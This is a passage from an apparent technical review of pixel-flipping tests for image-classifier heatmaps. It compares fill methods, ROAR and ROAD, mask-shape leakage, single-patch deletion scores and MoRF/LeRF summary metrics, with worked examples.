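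The filling order and the weights depend on the shape of the hole, not on what the picture shows, so a fence rail that enters the hole at an angle may fade out inside it. Small holes in smooth areas come out well, but large ones turn into a smear, which, like a blur, can resemble sky or cloth. *Image Inpainting Based On Coherence Transport With Adapted Distance Functions* (2010) set out to make the filling take account of what the picture shows.

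In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues chose simple inpainting because it avoids visual artefacts. It works best when the removed region is separate from its surroundings. For example, Bach and colleagues found that their Fisher vector classifier recognised horses largely by a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of the photographs. Replacing the tag with the surrounding background would leave almost the same photograph, but without the tag, which is the comparison a test needs. Inpainting works less well for a region in the middle of a dog, because the algorithm fills it with more fur.

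Filling from neighbours can also rebuild a picture from very few pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* includes a control experiment that uses noisy linear filling, a method from a test called ROAD. When a random 10 per cent of the pixels were kept and the rest filled in, a vision transformer gave the correct class an average probability of 52 per cent. When the pixels kept were a box of the same size at the centre of the image, the average was 13.5 per cent. The random pixels were chosen without regard to what the network used, but they were spread evenly enough for the fill to restore much of the photograph.

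When the least relevant pixels are removed first, such a fill can therefore give a heatmap a better score for having scattered relevance. In the same paper, with this removal order, integrated gradients ranked eighth of ten methods on one network when the mean colour replaced the removed pixels, and first with the noisy linear filling. Its heatmaps are fine and scattered, which may account for part of the change.

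Learned inpainting uses a neural network trained to fill holes. *BackFlip* (2024), which erases segments from pictures to help train networks that judge artistic images, describes a trade-off between quality and computation. Its learned method, LaMa, uses the whole image, but during training *BackFlip* uses only methods that need less computation, including Telea's. Another of its methods fills the whole segment with the mean or median colour of its boundary. For a pixel-flipping test, this has an advantage over using the segment's own mean, because the fill contains no information from the segment's interior.

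Diffusion models can produce more realistic content. They start with random noise in the hole and remove it in many small steps, guided by the surrounding picture. The results rarely show a visible seam, but their realism can bias the test. If the removed patch contained a dog's ear and the rest of the head is still visible, the model will probably paint another ear. The classifier's output then stays high, and the ear looks irrelevant even if the classifier relied on it. If the whole dog is gone, the model may add an object that is evidence for another class. The score then depends on what the diffusion model learned as well as on the classifier and the heatmap. In 2015, Samek and colleagues gave this kind of bias as a reason for preferring to replace removed pixels with noise.

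The amount of computation is a further obstacle. If each fill takes 50 steps, a 100-point curve for each of 1,000 images requires 5 million runs of the diffusion model, compared with 100,000 runs of the classifier. Different random starts also give different fills, so the experimenter should repeat the test and average the results.

### Replacements in two papers from 2026

Recent papers often use simple fills, sometimes several in one paper. In one test, *What Pixels Are Enough?* starts from a grey image and reveals the most relevant pixels step by step. To compare its heatmap method with others, it replaces removed pixels with the mean colour of the input, and it uses the noisy linear filling as a second check. Readers comparing two of its results need to look up which fill each one used.

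*MambaLIFT* (November 2026) chose in advance the mean colour as its main replacement and repeated the test with a blur of $\sigma = 10$. It compared its method with MambaLRP on 1,000 photographs, using a smaller and a larger version of the same network. With the mean colour, the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves was 4.16 for its method and 3.88 for MambaLRP on the smaller network, and 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger one.

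Blur reduced both leads. On the smaller network, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 0.22 to 0.35 with the mean colour and 0.003 to 0.12 with blur. On the larger network, it was 0.03 to 0.16 with the mean colour and −0.03 to 0.09 with blur, which includes zero. The paper concludes that the advantage depends on the replacement. The lead over integrated gradients was much larger, about 1.6 points on the smaller network, and fell only to between 1.2 and 1.3 with blur.

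*MambaLIFT* chose the settings for both leading methods by their scores with the mean colour on a separate set of photographs. It tried 15 combinations of settings for its own method and five for MambaLRP, so some of the lead with the mean colour may come from this tuning. The blur test is a more independent comparison of the two methods because it was not used to choose their settings.

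## Whether the output falls because evidence is gone or because the image looks strange

Every replacement, from a black square to an invented background, produces a picture unlike the photographs the network was trained on. Training shapes a network's output only for images like its training photographs, so its output for a changed image may be unreliable. If the output for "dog" falls after an experimenter blacks out the dog's head, the network may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to the black patch. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that running the original network on changed images cannot show which of these caused the fall.

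Hooker and colleagues' best evidence that an image's strangeness can lower the output is an experiment with random pixels. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks of the same design on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network could not use it.

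### What a random ordering can cancel out

Samek and colleagues chose noise for their photographs partly to see how the network behaves on unrealistic images, which they considered part of what the test examines. This is defensible, because a network computes an output for every possible image, and its response to a damaged photograph is as much a part of its behaviour as its response to an intact one. But people usually want a heatmap to explain why the network classified a particular photograph as it did, and a strong reaction to noise is poor evidence about that.

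A better defence is that the test compares heatmaps with each other and with a random ordering, and all of them damage the image. Suppose the drop in output after $k$ changes in the order of heatmap $h$ has two parts, the loss of evidence $E_h(k)$ and the effect of the damage $A_h(k)$. The heatmap's lead over a random ordering is then

$$D_h(k) - D_{\text{rand}}(k) = \big(E_h(k) - E_{\text{rand}}(k)\big) + \big(A_h(k) - A_{\text{rand}}(k)\big)$$

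This is a simplification, because the two parts interact in a real network, but it shows that the defence requires the damage to depend only on the number of changed pixels. In that case the second bracket is zero and the comparison is fair, however strange the images look. If the damage also depends on how the changed pixels are arranged, a heatmap can score better because it produces a more disruptive pattern.

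### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

The arrangement of the changed pixels does seem to matter. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, ran pixel flipping on the ImageNet validation photographs with six heatmap methods and a random ordering. They replaced pixels with zeros in one version and random noise in the other. At first, random masking made the output fall quickly compared with the heatmaps, and on the VGG-16 network the output fell faster than it did with Grad-CAM. This advantage shrank as they masked more of the image.

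With both replacements, the best three methods were sensitivity maps, deconvolution and the related guided backpropagation. These three choose isolated pixels, as a random ordering does, while Grad-CAM and the other two methods choose adjacent pixels. Scattered black pixels have edges on all sides, so they give the network's edge detectors far more to respond to than the same number of pixels in a solid block, which has edges only around its border.

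To separate the effect of the masked pixels' arrangement from that of their location, Wang and Wang took the $N$ pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and masked $n$ of them at random. They varied $N$ from 15,000 to 30,000, out of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. When $n$ equals $N$, the mask is the same as Grad-CAM's. When $n$ is smaller, the masked pixels are scattered within the area Grad-CAM ranked highest. On average, a share $n/N$ of them also belongs to Grad-CAM's top $n$. With $N$ = 20,000 and $n$ = 10,000, that share is half, so the scattered mask removes pixels that Grad-CAM ranks lower on average than its top 10,000.

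The scattered masks nevertheless lowered the output more than masking pixels in Grad-CAM's order did, and more than masking pixels scattered over the whole image. The gap was widest when the masks covered about half of the $N$ pixels. Wang and Wang conclude that the isolation of the pixels and the information in them both contribute greatly to the fall.

The experiment doesn't completely separate the damage from the loss of evidence, because removing every second pixel from a large area breaks up the texture throughout it and may also destroy more evidence than removing a solid block half the size. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not change the masked area, the isolation or the number of pixels without changing at least one of the others. Still, their result makes it hard to believe that the damage cancels out when a smooth heatmap is compared with a speckled one. It also gives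 some support to the suspicion that scattered pixels caused part of the fast early drop for integrated gradients in the 2020 review.

### When black squares look like a crossword

Damaging an image can also push a network towards particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. With half of each image removed at random, a ResNet-50 favoured a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", instead of spreading its predictions over all 1,000. It classified one photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", and the randomly blacked-out squares do make the picture look somewhat like one.

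Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. The black squares are meant to represent missing information, but they push this network toward other classes. Its predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. They also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how close the new predictions were to the original ones. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class.

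They then ran a version of pixel flipping that counts how often the predicted class changes. They used three LIME heatmaps and a random one. The LIME heatmaps explained the tested ResNet-50, the same type of network trained from a different random start, and a different type of network. Predictions changed at about the same rate with all four heatmaps. A test that gives a network's own heatmap and a random one similar scores is useless for ranking methods. However, LIME itself works by blacking out segments, so the heatmaps could be partly at fault.

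One type of network, the vision transformer, makes this problem simple to avoid. It turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called a token, that also records the patch's position. It can process any number of tokens, so an experimenter can leave some out instead of painting over the patches. Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer. Its predictions stayed spread over many classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. In the comparison of four heatmaps, the network's own heatmap did best, followed by the one from an otherwise identical network with a different random start.

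Leaving out tokens tests the original network without retraining it. But the network was trained only on complete sets of tokens, so an incomplete set is still unusual for it. To check whether this mattered, Jain and colleagues retrained both the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer with half the patches missing. The ResNet-50 became much less prone to change its predictions, while the vision transformer behaved almost as before. Leaving out tokens only works with whole patches, so it cannot test the order of pixels inside them. It also cannot be used on convolutional networks, which need a complete image.

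### Retraining the network on the changed images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more general remedy, which they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". If damaged images are unfamiliar to the network, the experimenter can train a network for which they are familiar:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the most relevant 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
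3. Train a new network from scratch on the changed training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the changed test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmap method.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" applied ROAR to ImageNet and two smaller data sets, one of birds and one of food. Sensitivity maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work when the original network was run on the changed images. When the network was retrained on changed images, all three methods did worse than a random ordering of the pixels, on every data set and for every share of pixels removed. They also did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

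SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did not help. But two variants did far better than random. One squares the 15 heatmaps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Hooker and colleagues left the reason for future work.

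Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR does not test the original network, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative for the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been unimportant, or other pixels may have contained the same information. They suggest that measuring at several levels of removal would reveal such duplication, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

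ROAR, which removes pixels and retrains the network, can give a bad score to a correct heatmap when the network relies on only one of several copies of the same information. Suppose the correct class depends on the sign of a number $z$, and an image has three pixels with values $x_1 = z + \eta$, $x_2 = z - \eta$ and $x_3 = \eta$, where $\eta$ is random noise. The original network computes $x_1 - x_3$, which equals $z$. If the experimenter sets $x_3$ to zero, the network's output becomes $z + \eta$ and it starts to make mistakes. A retrained network can use $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ instead, which also equals $z$. Accuracy then does not fall under ROAR, so a heatmap that correctly ranked $x_3$ high would get a bad score.

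Something similar happens in Hooker and colleagues' demonstration in favour of ROAR. They generated artificial data with 16 values per example, all disturbed by the same source of noise. Only four of the values contained information about the class, so they regarded a ranking that put the other 12 first as the worst possible. Removing those 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of a linear model that was not retrained, but with retraining, accuracy did not fall until the informative values began to be removed.

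Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, and it is one if the aim is to find which values are informative about the class. But a linear model fitted to such data will normally give the other 12 values some weight, because they help it subtract the shared noise. The model they tested probably used those values, so the quick fall without retraining at least partly reflected what the model relied on. ROAR measures how much information about the class the changed images still contain, and the original network may have used only part of it.

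ROAR also measures accuracy instead of the output for one class. Wang and Wang object to this even for linear models. If a pixel adds 5 to the score for "dog" and 5 to the score for "wolf", it may be the most relevant pixel for "dog", but removing it doesn't change which score is higher.

Training new networks on the changed images also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 changed data sets, including some that keep the most relevant pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, or 120 runs in all, and used the small images of CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet to limit the computation.

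### The shape of the hole can reveal the class

Retraining also introduces a problem, because the network can learn from which pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels blanks out pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A retrained network can then tell the classes apart by the position of the blank area. Its accuracy stays perfect, so the good heatmap gets the worst possible score.

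Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written $I(A; B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ tells us about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are gone, and $x'$ the changed image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side is how much the changed image reveals about the class, which limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the image beyond what the mask alone reveals, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself, and the third is what the mask would add to the changed image. If the removed pixels all have one fixed colour, the changed image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information. In the left-right example, that information is one bit, enough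 to separate the two classes.

The leak was large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without the images' colours. Given masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the network classified almost 80 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with about 85 per cent for a network that saw the full images. A second network identified the pixels that had the fixed colour with almost no errors.

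This leak may explain why some heatmaps did worse than random under ROAR. If their most relevant pixels trace the object, replacing them with the mean colour leaves an outline that the retrained network can learn to use, while replacing random pixels does not. The leak should matter less without retraining, because the original network was not trained on images with pixels removed.

### Filling from the neighbours instead of retraining

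If a network cannot see where the holes are, they can't reveal the class, and the image should also look less strange to the original network. Rong and colleagues therefore fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_p = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{q \in D_p} x_q + \frac{1}{12} \sum_{q \in G_p} x_q$$

Here $x_p$ is the new value of the removed pixel $p$, $D_p$ is the set of its four direct neighbours and $G_p$ is the set of its four diagonal ones. Each direct neighbour counts twice as much as a diagonal one, and the eight weights add up to one. When two neighbouring pixels are both missing, each appears in the other's equation, so the program solves all the equations together. Suppose two missing pixels $a$ and $b$ lie side by side across a vertical edge, and all the known pixels are 100 to the left of the edge and 160 to the right. The equations reduce to $a = 93.3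 + b/6$ and $b = 123.3 + a/6$, which give $a \approx 117$ and $b \approx 143$, so the edge is softer but still there. The program then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels as exact averages of their neighbours.

Rong and colleagues found that this fill let them skip the retraining. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), runs the original network on the filled images. Evaluating one heatmap method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

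The case for skipping retraining rests on a comparison of eight heatmap methods, ranked with and without it. When a fixed colour replaced the most relevant pixels first, the two rankings had almost nothing in common, with a rank correlation of 0.15. Using the neighbour fill instead raised the correlation to 0.84. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the same change raised it from 0.09 to 0.94. Rong and colleagues found similarly high agreement on larger photographs of food.

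The filled images may still look abnormal to the network even when the rankings agree. Rong and colleagues also report accuracies for SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, with the most relevant pixels removed first. The original network classifies 84.5 per cent of the intact images correctly.

| Fill | Network | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | Original | 44.1% | 14.7% | 10.9% |
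| Mean colour | Retrained | 74.9% | 75.0% | 65.2% |
| Neighbours and noise | Original | 67.7% | 45.6% | 24.6% |
| Neighbours and noise | Retrained | 69.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% |
| Generative network | Original | 74.5% | 66.6% | 25.5% |
| Generative network | Retrained | 74.8% | 70.7% | 59.4% |

The gap between the original and the retrained network is a rough measure of how much the fill disturbs the original. With 10 per cent of the pixels removed, the gap is 31 points for the mean colour and only 2 for the neighbour fill. The neighbour fill's gap grows to 22 points with half the pixels removed and 36 with 90 per cent removed. ROAD therefore deals with the objection well when a small share of the image is removed, but much less well when the share is large. Filling the pixels with a generative network, which learns to produce realistic content, works better when up to half the image is removed.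 Rong and colleagues decided against it because it takes a lot of computation to train, needs tuning and can add features that were not in the original image, such as new patterns on a dog's coat.

### Blurred heatmaps get better scores

Both ROAR and ROAD still respond to the shape of the mask. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; updated version presented in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred heatmaps slightly before running the two tests. The blur uses only the heatmap, not the network or the photograph, so it cannot add any information about the network. Any improvement in the scores after blurring should therefore raise suspicion.

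Smoothing a heatmap nearly always improved its score in tests by Song and colleagues. They used three data sets, nine kinds of heatmap and three proportions of removed pixels, which gives 81 comparisons. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. A smoothing filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a case of this. Its heatmaps scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM's under ROAR, and about the same after smoothing.

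Song and colleagues suspected that both tests reward solid masks. They compared two masks that don't depend on the network, one of random single pixels and one of a single random rectangle, on photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
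| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better on ROAR than the random pixels, although neither heatmap contains any information about the network. A retrained network can estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't do this for the middle of a large removed area.

Wang and Wang found the reverse without retraining: removing scattered pixels did more harm than removing solid blocks. Retraining shifts the advantage from speckled heatmaps to smooth ones, which may also explain why the two SmoothGrad variants that removed whole objects did well. Hooker and colleagues' random ordering of single pixels is then too easy a baseline for a smooth heatmap, and randomly placed blobs of the same size as the heatmap's would be a fairer one.

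The blurring result by itself is weaker evidence than the rectangles. A blur cannot add information, but it can make the information already there easier to use. If a heatmap consists of a correct broad pattern plus pixel-by-pixel noise, averaging neighbouring values removes much of the noise, so the blurred version may be a better guide to what the network used. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report how smooth the heatmaps are along with the scores, but don't recommend abandoning ROAR or ROAD.

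### Training on masked images beforehand

ROAR requires training a new network for every heatmap method and every share of removed pixels. Training one network on masked images from the start and using it for all the tests takes less computation. Brocki and Chung masked random pixels and small squares during training, and Jain and colleagues removed half the patches at random. For text classifiers, Hase, Xie and Bansal added similarly altered examples to the training data in 2021, according to Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth in *FunnyBirds*.

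Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, trained networks on both normal and damaged images from five collections, including birds, cars and human embryos. Each training step used one batch of each. They chose the damage at random from four kinds modelled on common tests, such as blacking out the most relevant areas or blurring everything else. To save time, they located the relevant areas with a rough map that averages the activations of the network's last layers.

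On the bird photographs, this raised accuracy on damaged images from 44.1 to 57.2 per cent and lowered it on intact ones from 76.6 to 74.1. On the cars, accuracy rose from 56.4 to 69.5 per cent on damaged images and stayed about the same on intact ones. On the colonoscopy images, accuracy fell slightly for both damaged and intact ones. The best heatmap method also varied somewhat less from photograph to photograph, on average, though not for every data set and score.

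Gomez and Mouchère's masks, unlike random ones, follow the image content, so a mask's shape may reveal the class and the network could learn to use it. They did not test for this.

This kind of test examines the network in use only if that network was trained with masks before it was put into use. A copy trained with masks afterward is a different network and may rely on different features. For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) recommends training with masks before the network is put into use. It adds masked words when it adapts RoBERTa, a general language model, to a task, and reports no loss of performance on 16 data sets. Gomez and Mouchère's results on images show that a small loss is possible, at least with their masks.

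Fine-tuning (training an existing network a little further) is a compromise between using the original network and training a new one from scratch. *F-Fidelity* (2024) uses it to reduce the out-of-distribution problem and reports that its test evaluates heatmaps better than earlier tests on several types of data. Because the fine-tuned network starts from the original weights, it is likely to stay closer to the original than a new one would, but the experimenter has to check how close.

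### Deleting one patch at a time

After 50 steps of pixel flipping, an image can contain almost any pattern of holes, and no training set covers them all. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) avoids this problem by removing only one patch at a time. It divides each image into 16 squares and fine-tunes the network for 30 rounds, with one randomly chosen square set to zero in half of the training images. Images with one missing square are then as familiar to the network as intact ones. The choice of square doesn't depend on the image, so it cannot reveal the class.

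To test a heatmap, they delete each square in turn, restoring the previous one, and record the drop in the class score. They then compare the drops with the relevance the heatmap gives to each square:

$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big(\text{relevance sums of the squares},\ \text{drops in score}\big)$$

IDSDS stands for in-domain single-deletion score, $N$ is the number of images, and $r$ is the rank correlation. Suppose an image had only four squares, with relevances of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and drops of 2, 4, 1 and 0. The top two squares are in the wrong order in the heatmap, so $r$ is 0.8.

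On ImageNet, fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent on intact photographs, and from 41.9 to 54.0 per cent on photographs with the most damaging square missing. So part of the original network's loss in accuracy came from the strange look of the damaged images, which fine-tuning could correct, and the rest probably came from missing evidence.

The fine-tuned network behaved much like the original. Its probability for the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, while a VGG-16 network's differed by 0.133. Its Grad-CAM heatmaps were also much closer to the original's than VGG-16's were. A heatmap method that does well on either the fine-tuned network or the original would therefore probably do well on the other, though this isn't guaranteed for a single photograph.

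Hesse and colleagues tested 23 heatmap methods, including some that work only with specially designed networks. Among the methods that work with any network, the best on ResNet-50 was a version of integrated gradients with a uniform baseline, which scored only 0.25. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small pieces of the image, scored 0.80 with its built-in heatmaps. This fits the linear argument, since a single relevance value per square can be right only if the squares contribute more or less independently.

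Hesse and colleagues also ran the single deletions on the original network, without fine-tuning. The two rankings of the heatmap methods had a correlation of 0.89, so fine-tuning made a modest difference overall, though it moved integrated gradients into first place ahead of Grad-CAM and its relatives. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM and its relatives came first in both the single deletions and the usual cumulative test. In Wang and Wang's experiment, by contrast, Grad-CAM did worse than random masking. A likely reason for the difference is that Hesse and colleagues removed whole squares, so no heatmap could gain from scattering its pixels.

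Keeping the damage so simple limits what the test can measure. On a 224-pixel image each square is 56 pixels wide, so the test cannot assess finer detail in a heatmap. With 64 squares instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate clearly. Deleting single squares also misses evidence that is present twice, such as a car's two headlights in different squares, so a heatmap that gives both a high relevance loses points. Cumulative pixel flipping would eventually remove both headlights.

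### Rendering birds without a part

Nobody knows what a camera would have recorded if the dog in a photograph had no ears, but a program that generates a picture can draw the scene again without them. Hesse and colleagues used this idea in 2023 for FunnyBirds, a collection of 50,500 rendered pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, chosen from a small stock of shapes and colours. To remove a beak, the program renders the same bird from the same angle without one. Whatever was behind the beak comes into view, so there is no hole to fill.

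A bird without a beak would still be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete birds, so the training set includes birds with missing parts. When such a bird fits several species, the training labels give each of them the same probability. If two species differ only in their beaks, the network should learn to give each a probability of one half when the beak is missing. The output then falls because the remaining parts no longer identify the species.

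In their test closest to pixel flipping, Hesse and colleagues removed one part at a time and compared the drop in the class score with the heatmap's total relevance inside that part. They used a rank correlation, as in their later test on photographs. All 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods they evaluated did poorly on this measure. The methods tended to find the important areas but were unreliable about which part mattered more.

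The network is not retrained for this test, so the heatmap comes from the same network that is tested on the birds without beaks. But that network was trained from the start on rendered birds to cope with missing parts, and a network for photographs may behave differently. When Hesse and colleagues later compared the results, the better baseline for integrated gradients was black on the rendered birds and uniform random values on ImageNet.

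## Turning the curve into a score

Two experimenters who use the same photographs, patches and fill can still disagree about which heatmap is better if they start from opposite ends of the ranking, record different outputs of the network, or summarise the curves differently.

### Which end of the ranking goes first

MoRF changes the highest-ranked pixels first to test whether the network can classify the image without them, while LeRF changes the lowest-ranked pixels first to test whether the highest-ranked ones are enough. When a photograph contains the same evidence twice, a heatmap can score well on one test and badly on the other.

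Suppose a photograph of a bicycle has ten patches, two showing one wheel each and eight showing background. Heatmap A ranks the wheels first and second, while heatmap B ranks one first and the other last. One network outputs 1 for "bicycle" if it sees at least one wheel and 0 otherwise. Another outputs 1 only if it sees both. The table gives the number of patches changed when the output reaches 0. A lower number is better for MoRF, and a higher number is better for LeRF.

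| Network | Heatmap | MoRF | LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wheel is enough | A | 2 | 10 |
| One wheel is enough | B | 10 | 10 |
| Both wheels necessary | A | 1 | 9 |
| Both wheels necessary | B | 1 | 1 |

On the first network, B gets the best possible LeRF result and the worst possible MoRF result. On the second network, these results are reversed. B is half right about the first network, since B's top patch is enough for that network to recognise the bicycle.

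Petsiuk and colleagues introduced insertion along with their deletion test. Insertion starts with an empty image and restores the original pixels, most relevant first, which is LeRF in reverse. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* points out that inserting the $k$ most relevant pixels gives the same image as removing all the others. For the toy classifier $f = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 3x_4$, LeRF produces outputs of 4, 7, 6, 4 and 0, and insertion produces 0, 4, 6, 7 and 4.

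LeRF and insertion are equivalent only if they cover the whole image and use the same replacement. If both stop after 15 per cent of the pixels, LeRF has tested only the lowest-ranked pixels and insertion only the highest-ranked. The replacements often differ too. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) describes a blurred image for insertion and a black one for deletion as the standard choices.

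Heatmaps that mark a few vital pixels tend to score better on deletion, and broader ones on insertion. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that erasing a class takes fewer pixels than preserving it. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports the trade-off for its own heatmap method, which covers cells of a grid. One grid size gave an insertion score of 0.402 and a deletion score of 0.097. Another gave a worse insertion score, 0.340, but a better deletion score, 0.090.

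A very sparse heatmap can also score badly when a test keeps more pixels than the heatmap marks. *What Pixels Are Enough?* kept the top 10 per cent of the pixels and filled in the rest. When its search for sufficient pixels ran for 500 steps instead of 50, the probability of the class fell from 79.6 to 73.1 per cent. The paper attributes this to the longer search marking, and therefore ranking, fewer pixels. The longer search did better in the paper's LeRF test over 90 per cent of the image, scoring 68.3 against 64.9.

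On real images, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* found strong negative correlations between MoRF and LeRF scores. Low scores are good on one test and high scores are good on the other, so a negative correlation means the results are consistent, and the paper suggests running only one test to save computation. But it calculated the correlations across images, separately for each heatmap method. They show that a method tends to do well on both tests for the same images, but not that the two tests rank different heatmaps the same way.

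### Which output to record

A class's probability can fall because another class's score has risen. In the earlier example with scores of 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "fox", covering a patch that raises only the "cat" score, to 6, would cut the probability of "dog" from 87 to 27 per cent. The patch may have contained evidence against a cat. A heatmap for the "dog" score correctly gives the patch no relevance, but a test that records the probability counts this as a mistake.

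Wang and Wang supported their objection to accuracy with a linear example that has two pixels and three classes. For class 1, pixel 1 has a relevance of 2 and pixel 2 has a relevance of 1. Pixel 1 also contributes 2.45 to class 2 and 2.24 to class 3, while pixel 2 contributes nothing to either.

| Removed | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Score of class 3 | Probability of class 1 | Predicted class |
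|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2.45 | 2.24 | 49% | 1 |
| Pixel 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 58% | 1 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | 2.45 | 2.24 | 26% | 2 |

Removing the more relevant pixel lowers the score further but raises the probability and leaves the prediction unchanged. Wang and Wang conclude that the test should record the score, because a heatmap for one class contains no information about the others.

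One can also change the heatmap to suit the output. A contrastive heatmap subtracts the relevances for the other classes, weighted by how strongly each competes:

$$R^{\text{contrast}}_t = R_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s R_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp S_s}{\sum_{k \neq t} \exp S_k}$$

In the example, pixel 1 now has a relevance of −0.35 and pixel 2 still has a relevance of 1, so pixel 2 correctly ranks above pixel 1 for both the probability and the prediction. For most gradient-based methods, this gives the same ranking as computing the heatmap from the softmax probability instead of the score.

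Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments behind this idea. They altered ImageNet photographs very slightly in the direction given by each heatmap, on nine networks. Changes based on ordinary sensitivity maps raised the class score, while changes based on contrastive maps raised the probability and the accuracy. They also tested bird photographs in which the network gave its second choice a probability above 10 per cent. On average, the second choice had 29 per cent of the combined probability of the top two classes. When they blurred everything except the regions with positive relevance for the second choice, its share rose to 46 per cent with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 76 per cent with the contrastive version. Which kind of heatmap scores better therefore depends heavily on which output the experimenter records.

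Accuracy over a data set is a cruder measure. *EvalAttAI* (2023) removes 5 per cent of the pixels at a time and compares the fall in accuracy with that for a random ordering. A photograph affects this curve only when another class scores higher than the correct one, so a confident prediction can lose much of its evidence without changing the curve. Accuracy is still a reasonable choice if the only aim is to find which pixels would change the decision.

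Models that write answers to questions about pictures have no single class score. *DEX-AR* (2026) instead records perplexity, which is high when the model assigns an answer a low probability. Removing important regions should therefore make the perplexity curve rise. Perplexity has no upper limit, so a few images with very high values could dominate an average.

### Combining the two ends

AOPC, the average drop in output along the MoRF curve, is closely related to the area under that curve. If $\bar f_{\text{MoRF}}$ is the average output over all points of the curve, including the start, then for one image

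$$\text{AOPC} = f(x) - \bar f_{\text{MoRF}}$$

For the same network, images and steps, the heatmap method with the largest AOPC therefore has the smallest average output. Small differences can arise if a program calculates the area by joining the points with straight lines.

Many papers now combine the two orders by subtracting one area from the other. The starting output cancels:

$$\bar f_{\text{LeRF}} - \bar f_{\text{MoRF}} = \text{AOPC}_{\text{MoRF}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{LeRF}}$$

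The symmetric relevance gain is a score of this kind. A random ordering scores zero on average, because reversing a random order gives another random order. In the bicycle example, heatmap A scores 0.73 on both networks and heatmap B scores 0 on both. Using the difference thus prevents B from winning because of one test, but B also scores no better than chance on the first network, where its top patch was sufficient.

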